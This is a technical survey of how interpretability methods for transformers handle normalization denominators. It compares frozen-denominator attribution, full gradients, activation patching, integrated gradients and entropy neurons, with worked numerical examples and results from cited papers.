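Ali and colleagues introduced the frozen denominator to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as a remedy for the relevance collapse that they had found in LayerNorm. LRP already has a standard rule for linear layers, which hands each output's relevance back to the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. LayerNorm becomes a linear layer once its scale factor $\alpha=1/\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$ is a constant, since all that remains is $\alpha$ times the centring matrix. Applying the standard rule gives what they call the LN-rule:

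$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij}-\frac1d)}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}(\delta_{i'j}-\frac1d)}\,R(y_j).$$

The factor $\alpha$ appears in both the numerator and denominator of the fraction, so it cancels. Summing the fraction over $i$ gives 1, so the inputs receive all the relevance that the outputs had.

This rule doesn't need separate code because, as Ali and colleagues observe, Gradient × Input on the network with detached denominators produces the same scores. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) writes out the argument for PyTorch's LayerNorm with its gain and bias, and notes that a similar rule applies to RMSNorm.

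Ali and colleagues also treat the attention weights as constants. This AH-rule turns a head into a weighted sum of token vectors, so the tokens supplying the queries get no relevance through that head, because they affect its output only through the weights. Likewise, $B$ gets a score of zero when the denominator is frozen, because it affects the first coordinate only by changing the scale. With both rules, the input scores added up to nearly the model's output on a sentiment task and a digit task. Ali and colleagues suspect that the remaining differences come from biases in the linear layers, which absorb relevance without passing it to any input.

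Later LRP methods kept this idea, often under the name "identity rule". AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual reference for an efficient version. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) closely follows AttnLRP and computes relevance as input times gradient in one backward pass, with modified backward rules for the nonlinearities, attention layers and normalization layers. HiLRP specifies the identity rule for LayerNorm, implemented by detaching the denominator. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) copies each output's relevance to the corresponding input, which it calls an approximation, on the assumption that normalization changes the scale of the activations but not how much each feature matters.

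For RMSNorm, copying and detaching give the same scores, because detaching gives input entry $i$ a score of $x_i g_i/r=y_i g_i$, which is the score of the matching output entry. For LayerNorm, the two methods give the same total but can divide it differently among the entries. Detaching gives entry $i$ a score of $x_i(g_i-\bar g)/\sigma$, where $\bar g$ is the mean of the gradient's entries, while copying gives it $(x_i-\mu)g_i/\sigma$.

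### Frozen denominators in circuit analysis

Circuits researchers also came to treat the denominator as a constant, because they wanted to write an activation as a sum of contributions. Direct logit attribution uses the stored value of the final denominator, so when the metric is a logit, it gives the same score as Gradient × Input at the last normalization with the denominator frozen.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the constant-denominator treatment from logits to internal features. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and used sparse dictionary learning to break each layer's output into features, directions of which only some are active at a time. They then traced each feature back to the earlier features that activated it, without patching.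 This requires a linear path between features, so they treated the standard deviation as a constant, "without changing the computational result". The activations on the given input do stay the same, but the linear path leaves out any effect that a feature has through the standard deviation.

He and colleagues discuss a similar omission in how their method handles MLPs. Activation functions such as GELU multiply a neuron's input by a gate that depends on that input, and their method freezes the gate. If one feature helps another by switching off a neuron that would have suppressed it, the frozen gate is zero and the method gives the helpful feature no credit through that neuron. They report a case where the method traced a feature mainly to bias terms, and conjecture that a neuron acting as an OR gate was responsible. The two-component example shows that freezing the standard deviation can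 hide suppression in the same way, though they do not examine this.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, apply the approach to much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose sparsely active features replace the model's MLPs. For a given prompt, they then build a "local replacement model", which holds the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run and adds a correction for the transcoder's reconstruction error. On that prompt, its activations and logits exactly match those of the original model.

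The result is an attribution graph, in which an edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation. To compute the derivative, Ameisen and colleagues run the backward pass through the original model with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the denominators. This freezes every nonlinearity between features, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. A feature that affects another only by changing a denominator has no edge to that other feature.

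Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, pushes linearity further still, to a whole language model from the input embeddings to the final output vector. He freezes the denominator in RMSNorm by detaching the copy of $x$ inside the variance, and also detaches the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each activation function. Many open-weight models have no biases in their linear layers, so after these changes the output is a sum of matrices applied to the input embeddings:

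$$y^*=\sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*.$$

Golden calls $J^+$ the detached Jacobian. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", multiplying it by the input embeddings reproduced the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error (the standard deviation of the mismatch divided by that of the output) of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings did not reproduce the outputs.

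The equality holds only at the input for which Golden computed the matrices. He states that it does not extend to nearby inputs and that every new sequence needs its own detached Jacobian. For a single RMSNorm, for example, the detached Jacobian is $I/r$, which maps $x$ to the correct output. But it maps $1.01x$ to an output 1% too long, because the real RMSNorm returns the same vector for both. The ordinary Jacobian maps $x$ to zero, so it cannot reconstruct the output, but it correctly predicts that lengthening $x$ does not change the output.

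### Freezing the forward pass as well

So far the frozen denominator has affected only the gradient. One can also keep it fixed while running the model on a patched activation, so that every LayerNorm divides by the value stored from the original run. Here $\bar f$ denotes the metric with fixed denominators, and $f$ denotes the metric when the model recomputes them. At the original activation $a$ we have $\bar f(a)=f(a)$, but the two generally differ once the activation changes.

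The frozen gradient is the exact gradient of $\bar f$. The frozen score is therefore a first-order estimate of

$$\bar f(a')-\bar f(a),$$

the effect of the patch with the scale held fixed, whereas ordinary activation patching measures $f(a')-f(a)$. A researcher who freezes only the backward pass and checks the scores against ordinary patching can discover how much the frozen denominators cost. If the patched runs use frozen denominators too, this error vanishes from the comparison because the target has moved. Removing $B$ from the two-component stream while still dividing by 3.536 leaves the metric at 0.849. The measured effect is 0, the frozen score is 0, and the perfect agreement conceals the fact that $B$ suppresses $A$ in the real model.

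The effect at a fixed scale still shows how much of the output a component supplied, given the scale the model actually used. Some researchers regard this as a better guide to importance than the effect of removing the component. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Ablating a component usually shrinks the denominator, which scales up the remaining components and can partly make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda had identified this as a form of self-repair. Edin and colleagues argue that ordinary gradients include this compensation and so underestimate the component. They freeze the denominator in the backward pass to measure the component's contribution before any rescaling.

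Edin and colleagues defend treating the denominator as a constant with an analogy about a firing squad, which they use mainly for attention. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner, holding back only one of them changes nothing, so each looks innocent. Their responsibility becomes clear only when both are held back. Edin and colleagues therefore aim to estimate the effect of perturbing several components together, and they consider single-component effects misleading when components can substitute for one another.

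The analogy holds for the denominator only in some cases. Deleting both $A$ and $B$ lowers the metric by 0.849, the sum of their frozen scores, while their full-gradient scores sum to zero. But if anything remains in the stream after a joint deletion, the model rescales it, and the frozen scores omit that change just as they do for a single component. The rescaling is also not always a repair, since removing $B$ makes $A$ contribute more than it did in the original run, and that increase is $B$'s entire effect.

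Ameisen and colleagues perturbed a network with frozen denominators and the original model in the same way, then compared the effects. One layer after the perturbation, the effects in the two networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The direction of the effects remained significantly correlated, but their size could be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization denominators are the reason.

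That explanation is plausible. If a perturbation lengthens the residual stream vector, the original model divides by a larger number at every later normalization, whereas the frozen network passes the change on at its original scale. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the denominators, because the replacement model also substitutes transcoder features for the MLPs, and errors in those features also accumulate over layers. The size errors also grew worse with larger dictionaries, even though the denominators are missing at every dictionary size. Testing the explanation would require restoring the denominators in the replacement model and keeping everything else the same.

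The frozen graphs partly predict how the original model responds to interventions. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another, summed over all paths in the graph, with the relative change in the second feature when the first was ablated. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. A graph can rank influences fairly well even if it gets the size of an intervention's effect wrong.

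### Conservation and faithfulness

The LRP literature justifies freezing the denominator mainly on the grounds that it satisfies conservation, the requirement that the scores add up to the output. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to attribution patching. Its method multiplies the change in an activation by an LRP coefficient instead of the gradient, and uses the LN-rule for every LayerNorm and RMSNorm. The paper adopts the rule to prevent relevance collapse, but the method's aim is to approximate activation patching, and conservation doesn't by itself show that the rule helps with that.

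Conservation alone cannot identify the right scores, because many sets of scores satisfy it. In the two-component example, the frozen scores of 0.849 and 0 add up to the metric. Dividing the metric in proportion to each component's share of the squared length gives $A$ 0.306 and $B$ 0.543, which also add up to 0.849 but credit most of the output to $B$, the component that suppresses it. Golden's reconstruction has the same limitation, because the matrix only has to map one particular input to the right output, and infinitely many matrices do.

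Scores can add up while correctly giving $B$ a negative value. Ali and colleagues list Shapley values among the methods that satisfy conservation. A component's Shapley value is its exact effect averaged over every order of adding the components to an empty stream. If $A$ comes first, it raises the metric by 1.414 and $B$ then lowers it by 0.566. If $B$ comes first, it leaves the metric unchanged and $A$ then raises it by 0.849. The averages are 1.131 for $A$ and −0.283 for $B$, and they sum to 0.849. Freezing the denominator thus makes the scores add up with little computation, but it loses $B$'s suppression.

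Frozen scores can all have the right sign and still be the wrong size. For the same stream $(3,4)$, suppose the metric is the sum of the two normalized coordinates, 1.980. The frozen scores are 0.849 for $A$ and 1.131 for $B$, which add up exactly to the metric. Removing either component leaves a metric of 1.414, so each has an exact effect of 0.566. The frozen score is therefore 50% too high for $A$ and 100% too high for $B$, and it ranks $B$ above $A$ although their effects are equal. The full gradient does worse in this case, with scores of +0.136 for $A$ and −0.136 for $B$. It gives $B$ the wrong sign because shortening $B$ slightly would raise the metric, even though removing it entirely lowers the metric.

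When the comparison is with another prompt, conservation guarantees still less. Suppose that the patch replaces the whole final stream $x$ with $x'$, whose denominator is $r'$. For a linear metric, the components' frozen scores sum to

$$\frac{g\cdot x'}{r}-\frac{g\cdot x}{r},$$

whereas the true change is

$$\frac{g\cdot x'}{r'}-\frac{g\cdot x}{r}.$$

Conservation guarantees only that the second term, the metric on the original prompt, is correct. The first term is correct only if the two denominators are equal or $g\cdot x'$ is zero. If $x' = 2x$, the frozen scores predict that the metric will double, but it stays the same, as the full gradient predicts. If $x'$ has the same length as $x$, the frozen scores add up to the right change, as they did for the swap from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$. Two prompts that differ in a single name often produce final streams of similar length, so the scale hardly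 changes and freezing works well at this normalization.

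## How the error grows with the size of the change

Patching can change an activation by a large amount, and neither gradient gives the exact effect of a finite change. The error depends on the size of the change and its angle to the residual stream. For a single normalization followed by a linear readout, the exact effect has a closed form, so we can compare the two estimates with it directly.

### The exact effect at one normalization

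Let $x$ be the stream entering an RMSNorm with denominator $r$, and ignore $\epsilon$. Let the metric be the dot product of the normalized vector with a fixed vector $g$. A logit difference has this form at the final normalization, once averaging has removed the bias. Split a change $\Delta$ in the stream into a multiple of $x$ and a perpendicular part $p$:

$$\Delta=\alpha x+p,\qquad x^\top p=0,\qquad \|p\|=\beta\|x\|.$$

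Two numbers then describe the readout:

$$G=\frac{g^\top x}{r},\qquad H=\frac{g^\top p}{r}.$$

$G$ is the current metric, and $H$ is what the perpendicular part would add to it at the old denominator. ($H$ no longer stands for the matrix of second derivatives.) By Pythagoras, the new stream $(1+\alpha)x+p$ is $\sqrt{(1+\alpha)^2+\beta^2}$ times as long as the old one. The denominator grows by the same factor, so the exact effect is

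$$E=\frac{(1+\alpha)G+H}{\sqrt{(1+\alpha)^2+\beta^2}}-G.$$

The full gradient drops the part of the change along $x$, while the frozen gradient keeps all of it at the old scale:

$$\hat E_{\text{full}}=H,\qquad \hat E_{\text{frozen}}=\alpha G+H.$$

Kramár and colleagues analyze the error with the same geometry in an appendix. They treat the normalized vector as the model's output and measure each estimate's distance from it. The formulas above apply to a single number read from that vector, so an estimate can also have the wrong sign. These formulas follow directly from the definition of RMSNorm, and neither they nor the numbers below come from that appendix.

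Suppose the metric is $G=4$ and the perpendicular part points in a direction that raises it, with $H=2\beta$:

| Change to the stream | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $H$ | Exact | Full gradient | Frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a short perpendicular vector | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Add a perpendicular vector as long as the stream | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 2 | 2 |
| Halve the stream and add a perpendicular vector | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | −1 |
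| Halve the stream | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Swap the stream for a perpendicular one of equal length | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

Freezing the denominator is exact for the swap in the last row and for any other change that preserves the length of the stream. The full gradient has the wrong sign for the swap because it accounts for adding the new vector but not for removing the old one. When the change only rescales the stream, as in the fourth row, the full gradient is exact and the frozen one wrongly predicts a drop.

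For the large perpendicular addition, both estimates are 2, but the exact effect is only 0.24. The second and third rows have the same exact effect because the two new streams point in the same direction and normalization removes the difference in their lengths. However, the full-gradient estimate halves from the second row to the third, and the frozen-gradient estimate changes sign.

### The terms that the gradients omit

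Expanding the exact effect to second order in the size of the change gives

$$E\approx H-\alpha H-\tfrac12\beta^2 G.$$

The full gradient leaves out the last two terms. The term $-\alpha H$ arises because a longer stream reduces the perpendicular part's contribution, and a shorter one increases it. The term $-\frac12\beta^2G$ arises because the perpendicular part lengthens the stream, which shrinks the metric's existing value. This second term is −0.02 in the first row of the table, which accounts for almost all of the gap between the estimate of 0.2 and the exact value of 0.18.

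The frozen gradient also omits these two terms, and it wrongly includes $\alpha G$, which is first order. Halving a small change reduces the second-order errors to a quarter but only halves $\alpha G$. The full gradient is therefore more accurate for small enough changes, unless $\alpha$ or $G$ is zero.

Freezing can still be more accurate when the stream's length barely changes. To second order, the relative change in length is $\lambda=\alpha+\frac12\beta^2$. Apart from the term $-\alpha H$, which the two errors share, the frozen gradient is off by $\lambda G$ and the full gradient by $\frac12\beta^2G$, so freezing is better if $|\lambda|<\frac12\beta^2$. For a patch whose perpendicular part is 10% as long as the stream, this means the stream's length must change by less than half a percent.

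When $\alpha$ is zero the two gradients agree, but this does not make them accurate. Nanda's argument that vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal explains why $\alpha$ is often small. It does not make $\beta$ small, and the error depends on $\beta$ too. Here is the same example, with $G=4$ and $H=2\beta$, as a purely perpendicular addition grows:

| $\beta$ | Exact | Either gradient | Gradient plus second-order terms |
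|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 4 | −4 |
| 3 | −0.84 | 6 | −12 |

The exact effect peaks at $\beta=0.5$, returns to zero at $\beta=4/3$ and then turns negative, approaching −2 as the new vector becomes much larger than everything else. The gradient estimate keeps rising linearly. A component that writes a long enough vector in a helpful direction can therefore lower the metric while receiving a large positive score.

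The second-order correction works well up to $\beta=0.5$ but is worse than no correction by $\beta=3$, where adding more terms would not help. If we replace $\Delta$ with $t\Delta$, where $t$ is complex, the square root in the exact formula vanishes at two values of $t$, both of magnitude $\|x\|/\|\Delta\|$. Except for pure rescaling, the Taylor series around $t=0$ cannot converge for larger $|t|$. The actual change corresponds to $t=1$, so the series diverges whenever the change is longer than the stream it modifies.

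### Which estimate lies closer

Nanda proposed freezing the denominators as a possible remedy for large patches. He considers this principled as long as the model does not use the division to compute anything meaningful. TransformerLens users can do this without changing any code by patching in the cached denominators, so that no gradient flows through them. Kramár and colleagues worked out when freezing should help.

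Write $\rho$ for the ratio of the new stream's length to the old one's, and $c$ for the cosine of the angle between them. Setting their two error formulas against each other and simplifying, the frozen estimate of the output vector is closer exactly when

$$|c|\,|\rho-1|<1-c.$$

If the cosine between the old and new streams is 0.99, freezing the denominator is better only when their lengths are within about 1% of each other. At a cosine of 0.9, the lengths can differ by up to 11%. At 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, freezing is better for any new stream less than twice as long as the old one. This agrees with Kramár and colleagues' rule of thumb that freezing helps below a cosine of one half, apart from unusual cases, and mostly hurts when the two vectors are close. They did not test this on a trained model, but they expect freezing to be unhelpful for heads and neurons, whose patches are small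 relative to the stream, and helpful for whole streams, which may point in quite different directions while having similar lengths.

An estimate that is closer to the true output vector can still have a larger error in a metric. When the stream is halved and gains a perpendicular vector of half its old length (the third row of the first table), the frozen estimate is closer to the true output vector (a distance of 0.29 against 0.36, in units of the output's length) but has a larger error in the metric (1.24 against 0.76). The metric error is larger because the readout depends strongly on the direction in which the frozen estimate falls short.

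### Heads and whole streams in GPT-2 small

On the IOI task, Nanda found that the estimates were good for head outputs but bad for whole residual streams and the first MLP layer, which fits this dependence on size. For the first MLP layer, $\beta$ can be large because the early stream contains little besides that layer's output. The estimates were also good for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside each head, and it made little difference whether he patched a head at every position or at one position at a time. Even the bad stream estimates gave a rough picture of where the information about the names travels.

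The failure near the end of the model surprised Nanda. He had expected gradient estimates for the last streams to be almost perfect, since little besides the unembedding follows, and he blamed LayerNorm. The exact formula puts a limit on how much of the error the final normalization can cause. For a swap between two equally long streams with cosine $c$, it reduces to

$$E=H-(1-c)\,G,$$

so the full gradient is off by $(1-c)G$. Now take a symmetric IOI pair, where the metric goes from $-m$ on the corrupted prompt to $m$ on the clean one. The true effect of swapping the final stream is $2m$, and the full gradient gives $(1+c)m$. It falls 5% short if the cosine is 0.9, and 50% short if the streams are perpendicular. To lose more than half the effect at this one normalization, the two streams would have to point in partly opposite directions or differ in length.

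Earlier residual streams pass through more normalizations, but also through more of the other nonlinearities. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small did not make gradient estimates for its residual streams more accurate. This is evidence that the division is not the main reason those estimates fail.

Nanda names other causes of error that can arise with a large patch. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 has almost no gradient, even if the patch would move it to the opposite extreme. A whole residual stream also carries several features at once. If a later layer responds only when two of them occur together, patching the stream supplies both, but a linear estimate adds their separate effects and misses the combined one. He also found that the linear estimate flags backup heads, which take over when a name mover head fails. Their attention patterns vary strongly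 along the path from one activation to the other, but the variations largely cancel over the full step.

### Second-order errors in trained models

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the omitted terms in whole networks instead of a single normalization. They write the error of attribution patching as the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion plus a remainder, which they bound by a constant times the cube of the change's length. The bound assumes the metric is smooth all along the patch, which they note is true of normalization layers away from inputs with zero variance.

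A correction adds the quadratic term to the gradient estimate. Differentiating the gradient once more along the direction of the patch gives this term without computing the full matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads, with the log-probability of the correct next token as the metric. They averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. For GPT-2 on the IOI task, the correction reduced the error from 18.07% to 12.00%. Splitting the patch into five shorter steps and correcting each one reduced it to 2.97%.

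On Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, the same correction increased the error from 22.34% to 47.48%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that they lie outside the range in which the Taylor expansion converges. A third-order expansion also failed, but taking five shorter steps reduced the error to 18.03%. A single normalization behaves this way when the change is longer than the stream. However, attention, the MLPs and the final softmax also make the metric nonlinear along a patch, and the experiment does not separate their effects from that of the division.

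In GPT-2, the median estimate of how fast the second derivatives change along a patch also depended on depth, falling from 0.065 for heads in the first layer to 0.0001 for heads in the last. Zhang and Wang attribute this drop to the shorter path from late layers to the output. If the residual stream grows with depth, that would have a similar effect, because the third derivatives of a normalization are inversely proportional to the cube of its input's length. Both explanations predict larger errors early in the model.

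To find unreliable estimates in advance, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the gradient estimate. A ratio near 1 means the omitted quadratic term could cancel the estimate or double it. In GPT-2, the ratio was 1.32 for a head that detects duplicate tokens, and attribution patching had underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimate, so a researcher who verified only the top 20 estimates would have missed it. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose relative error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

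A small ratio does not guarantee a good estimate when the change is large. In the third row of the first table, the two second-order terms are $-\alpha H=0.5$ and $-\frac12\beta^2G=-0.5$, so they cancel and the ratio is zero. But the full gradient is about four times too high, and the error comes entirely from the higher-order terms. The second-order terms also cancel in the last row, where the estimate has the wrong sign.

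Zhang and Wang report that the correction takes two backward passes per head. Patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect, so the correction is more useful for explaining errors than for saving compute on a single component.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) run a limited number of exact patches and use the errors these reveal to adjust the remaining estimates. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The errors were also biased in one direction, and the same components had inaccurate estimates on different prompts of the same task.

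The second-order terms of a normalization would produce both of the first two patterns. Tripling the length of a change makes the error $-\frac12\beta^2G$ nine times as large, so the components with the longest changes account for most of the error. Its sign depends only on the current metric, so it is the same for every component on a given prompt. Zhang and colleagues do not trace the errors to any particular nonlinearity, so this explanation is possible but untested.

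Because the errors share a sign, Zhang and colleagues can correct many estimates with few exact measurements. They measure a small, representative sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for all the unmeasured components. They use the rest of the budget for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. For the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with a method that takes the same time but uses all of it to verify the largest estimates.

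### How far direct logit attribution misses

The most direct measurement of the error from freezing the denominator compares direct logit attribution (DLA), which keeps the stored final denominator, with the direct effect. Baroni and colleagues computed both for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token as the metric. The average absolute difference between the two was 49.07% of the average absolute direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.92% to 66.10%.

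After ordinary fine-tuning that kept LayerNorm, the error was 57.85%. The interval for that model, 38.52% to 74.52%, overlaps the first one heavily, so the increase may be due to chance. Either way, fine-tuning alone does not explain why the error is zero in the model without LayerNorm.

An error of this size may seem odd for heads, which are small parts of the stream. Suppose DLA gives a component the score $D$, and deleting the component makes the stream $\rho$ times as long. Then

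$$D-\mathrm{DE}=(G-D)\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right).$$

The error is proportional to $G-D$, the part of the metric that the other components supply. A small change in the denominator rescales all of that part, so the error can be large compared with one head's contribution. If a head supplies 1% of the logit, deleting it has to shorten the stream by only a third of 1% to produce an error of about half the direct effect.

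Splitting the stream into smaller components does not remove the problem. Suppose the final stream is the sum of $K$ mutually orthogonal vectors of equal length, each supplying $1/K$ of the metric. Deleting one leaves the metric at

$$\frac{(1-1/K)\,G}{\sqrt{1-1/K}}=G\sqrt{1-\frac1K}\approx G-\frac{G}{2K}.$$

The direct effect is therefore about $G/2K$. DLA gives $G/K$, which is twice the true value. The full gradient gives zero, because each component's share of the metric equals its share of the squared length. As $K$ grows, each deletion becomes a smaller change, but both relative errors stay the same because the true effect shrinks as fast as the error.

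The 49% figure applies only to freezing at the final normalization, not to gradients taken through the whole model. It also applies to deletion, whereas patching between two similar prompts would usually change the denominator less and so produce a smaller error. The error also depends on the metric. A single logit includes any offset shared by all the logits, and a new denominator rescales this offset along with the rest. The offset cancels in a logit difference, so the relative error could differ considerably from the one Baroni and colleagues measured.

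### Integrated gradients between two prompts

Integrated gradients address the error directly by averaging the gradient over the whole path from the old activation to the new one:

$$\hat E_{\mathrm{IG}}=(a'-a)^\top\int_0^1\nabla f\big(a+t(a'-a)\big)\,dt.$$

If only this activation changes, the integral equals $f(a')-f(a)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the estimate is exact with enough steps. This requires the full gradient, because the frozen gradient is not the derivative of $f$.

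Averaging the gradient over a few points along the path is often enough. For the perpendicular addition as long as the stream, both gradients predicted 2, but the exact effect was 0.243. The slope of the metric is 2 at the start of the path, zero halfway along and −0.71 at the end. Its average over five evenly spaced points (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% along the path) is 0.236. For the swap to a perpendicular stream of equal length, averaging over the same five points gives −2.01. The exact effect is −2, whereas the full gradient at the start predicted +2.

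These paths stay away from the origin, so the gradient changes smoothly along them. Between two equally long streams with cosine $c$, the stream is shortest halfway along the path, where its length is $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ times the original. This factor is 0.97 for a cosine of 0.9 and still 0.71 for perpendicular streams.

The method takes too much compute to replace patching if it is applied to one component at a time. Zhang and Wang use it as a baseline, and estimate that ten steps per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. A single forward pass with the patched head gives the same quantity exactly. Moving all activations along their paths together takes much less compute, because each backward pass gives gradients for every component. But the gradient for one component then comes from points where the others have moved too, so its score no longer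 measures the effect of patching that component alone.

### Why a path to zero fails

Scaling a whole stream $x$ down to zero changes the normalized output almost only near the origin, so a sum over a few dozen evenly spaced steps misses most of the change, as Mehri and colleagues showed. Taking more steps helps only slowly. For a stream with a root mean square of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the length of the normalized vector at the point $sx$, relative to its final value, is very nearly

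$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}},\qquad\text{with slope}\qquad\frac{\epsilon}{(s^2+\epsilon)^{3/2}}.$$

Even 1,000 evenly spaced steps, with the gradient taken at the far end of each, recover only 84% of the total. Including the origin in the sample makes the sum too large, because the slope there is $1/\sqrt\epsilon\approx316$. In a 50-step sum, this one point contributes more than six times the entire output.

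Scaling the token embeddings to zero causes this problem at the first normalization, where the stream contains only embeddings. The first attention layer then receives nearly the same input as in the original run for almost the whole path. Deleting one head does not cause the problem, because the rest of the stream keeps the vector away from the origin.

Taking more steps, or concentrating them near the origin, makes the total come out right. It does not give sensible scores to the separate components. Near the origin the denominator is tiny, which greatly magnifies the perpendicular part of the gradient. If all the components of $x$ shrink to zero together, the exact integral for component $k$ is approximately

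$$\frac{x^\top c_k}{\|x\|^2}\,G+\ln\!\left(\frac{2r}{\sqrt\epsilon}\right)s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is its full-gradient Gradient × Input score. The first term is the component's share of the squared length times the metric, and these terms add up to $G$. The scores $s_k$ sum to zero, so the logarithm in front of them has no effect on the total, however large it is.

In the two-component stream $(3,4)$, $A=(3,0)$ supplies the metric of 0.849 and $B=(0,4)$ suppresses it. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the logarithm is 7.71, so $A$ scores 4.49 and $B$ scores −3.65. The scores add up to 0.849, as they should, but deleting $A$ lowers the metric by only 0.849 and deleting $B$ raises it by 0.566. Reducing $\epsilon$ to $10^{-6}$ barely changes the model's output on this stream but increases $A$'s score to 5.12.

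## Components that act by changing the denominator

Freezing the denominator does little harm to the score of a component that affects the output mainly through the direction it writes in. But some components act mainly by increasing the norm of the residual stream. Nanda called freezing principled as long as the model does not use the division to compute anything meaningful, a condition that does not hold for these components.

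### Confidence neurons

A few neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 have unusually large output weights, but their output hardly favours any token over another. Training penalizes large weights, so these would have shrunk unless they helped to reduce the loss. Earlier researchers had suggested that such neurons regulate the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons do this. They use the name entropy neurons, while Baroni and colleagues use confidence neurons.

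The mechanism relies on directions in the residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues computed its singular values, which measure how much it scales vectors along each of 768 perpendicular directions, and found a sharp drop to nearly zero around the 755th. The last dozen or so directions form an effective null space, where even a long vector barely changes the logits. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space.

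Suppose the rest of the final stream has length 10 and gives three candidate tokens the logits 4, 2 and 0. A neuron then adds a vector of length 7.5 that lies in the unembedding's null space and is perpendicular to the rest of the stream. The numerators of the logits stay the same, but the stream's length rises to $\sqrt{10^2+7.5^2}=12.5$. The denominator is now 1.25 times as large, so the logits shrink to 3.2, 1.6 and 0. The model becomes less confident, as the top token's probability falls from 87% to 80% and the last token's rises from 1.6% to 3.3%, but the order of the tokens does not change.

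The metric is the gap between the top two logits, which is 1.6 with the neuron active. With the denominator frozen, the neuron's vector changes no logit, so the frozen score is zero however much its activation changes. The full gradient also includes the effect of the change in the stream's length. The table compares both scores with the exact change in the metric when the neuron's vector shrinks to length 5, its average in this example, and when the vector is removed.

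| Change to the neuron | Exact | Full gradient | Frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink its vector from 7.5 to 5 | +0.189 | +0.192 | 0 |
| Delete it | +0.400 | +0.576 | 0 |

The full gradient is almost exact for the smaller change and 44% too high for the deletion.

Stolfo and colleagues used mean ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to its average over a dataset, to measure how much of the neuron's effect goes through the final denominator. They computed the average absolute change in loss once with the denominator recomputed and once with it held at its original value. Over 25,600 tokens of web text, the two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small they differed substantially, and in some cases holding the denominator fixed left only a small fraction of the effect. They found similar neurons in the other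 models they examined, including Pythia, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

### When shrinking the logits helps

Whether an entropy neuron raises or lowers the loss depends on whether the model's prediction is right. Let $\ell_i$ be the logits, $p_i$ the probabilities and $t$ the correct token. If the neuron shrinks every logit by a small fraction $\delta$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx\delta\Big(\ell_t-\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i\Big).$$

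With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probability-weighted average logit is 3.70. If the top token is correct, the loss rises by $0.30\,\delta$. If the last token is correct, it falls by $3.70\,\delta$. The neuron therefore raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it much more when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues observed this pattern for neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, and describe it as hedging.

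Under this formula, the increases and decreases in loss would cancel on average if the correct tokens occurred exactly as often as the model's probabilities imply. A researcher who averages signed attribution scores for the loss over many tokens could then find almost no effect, even with the full gradient. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this by averaging absolute changes.

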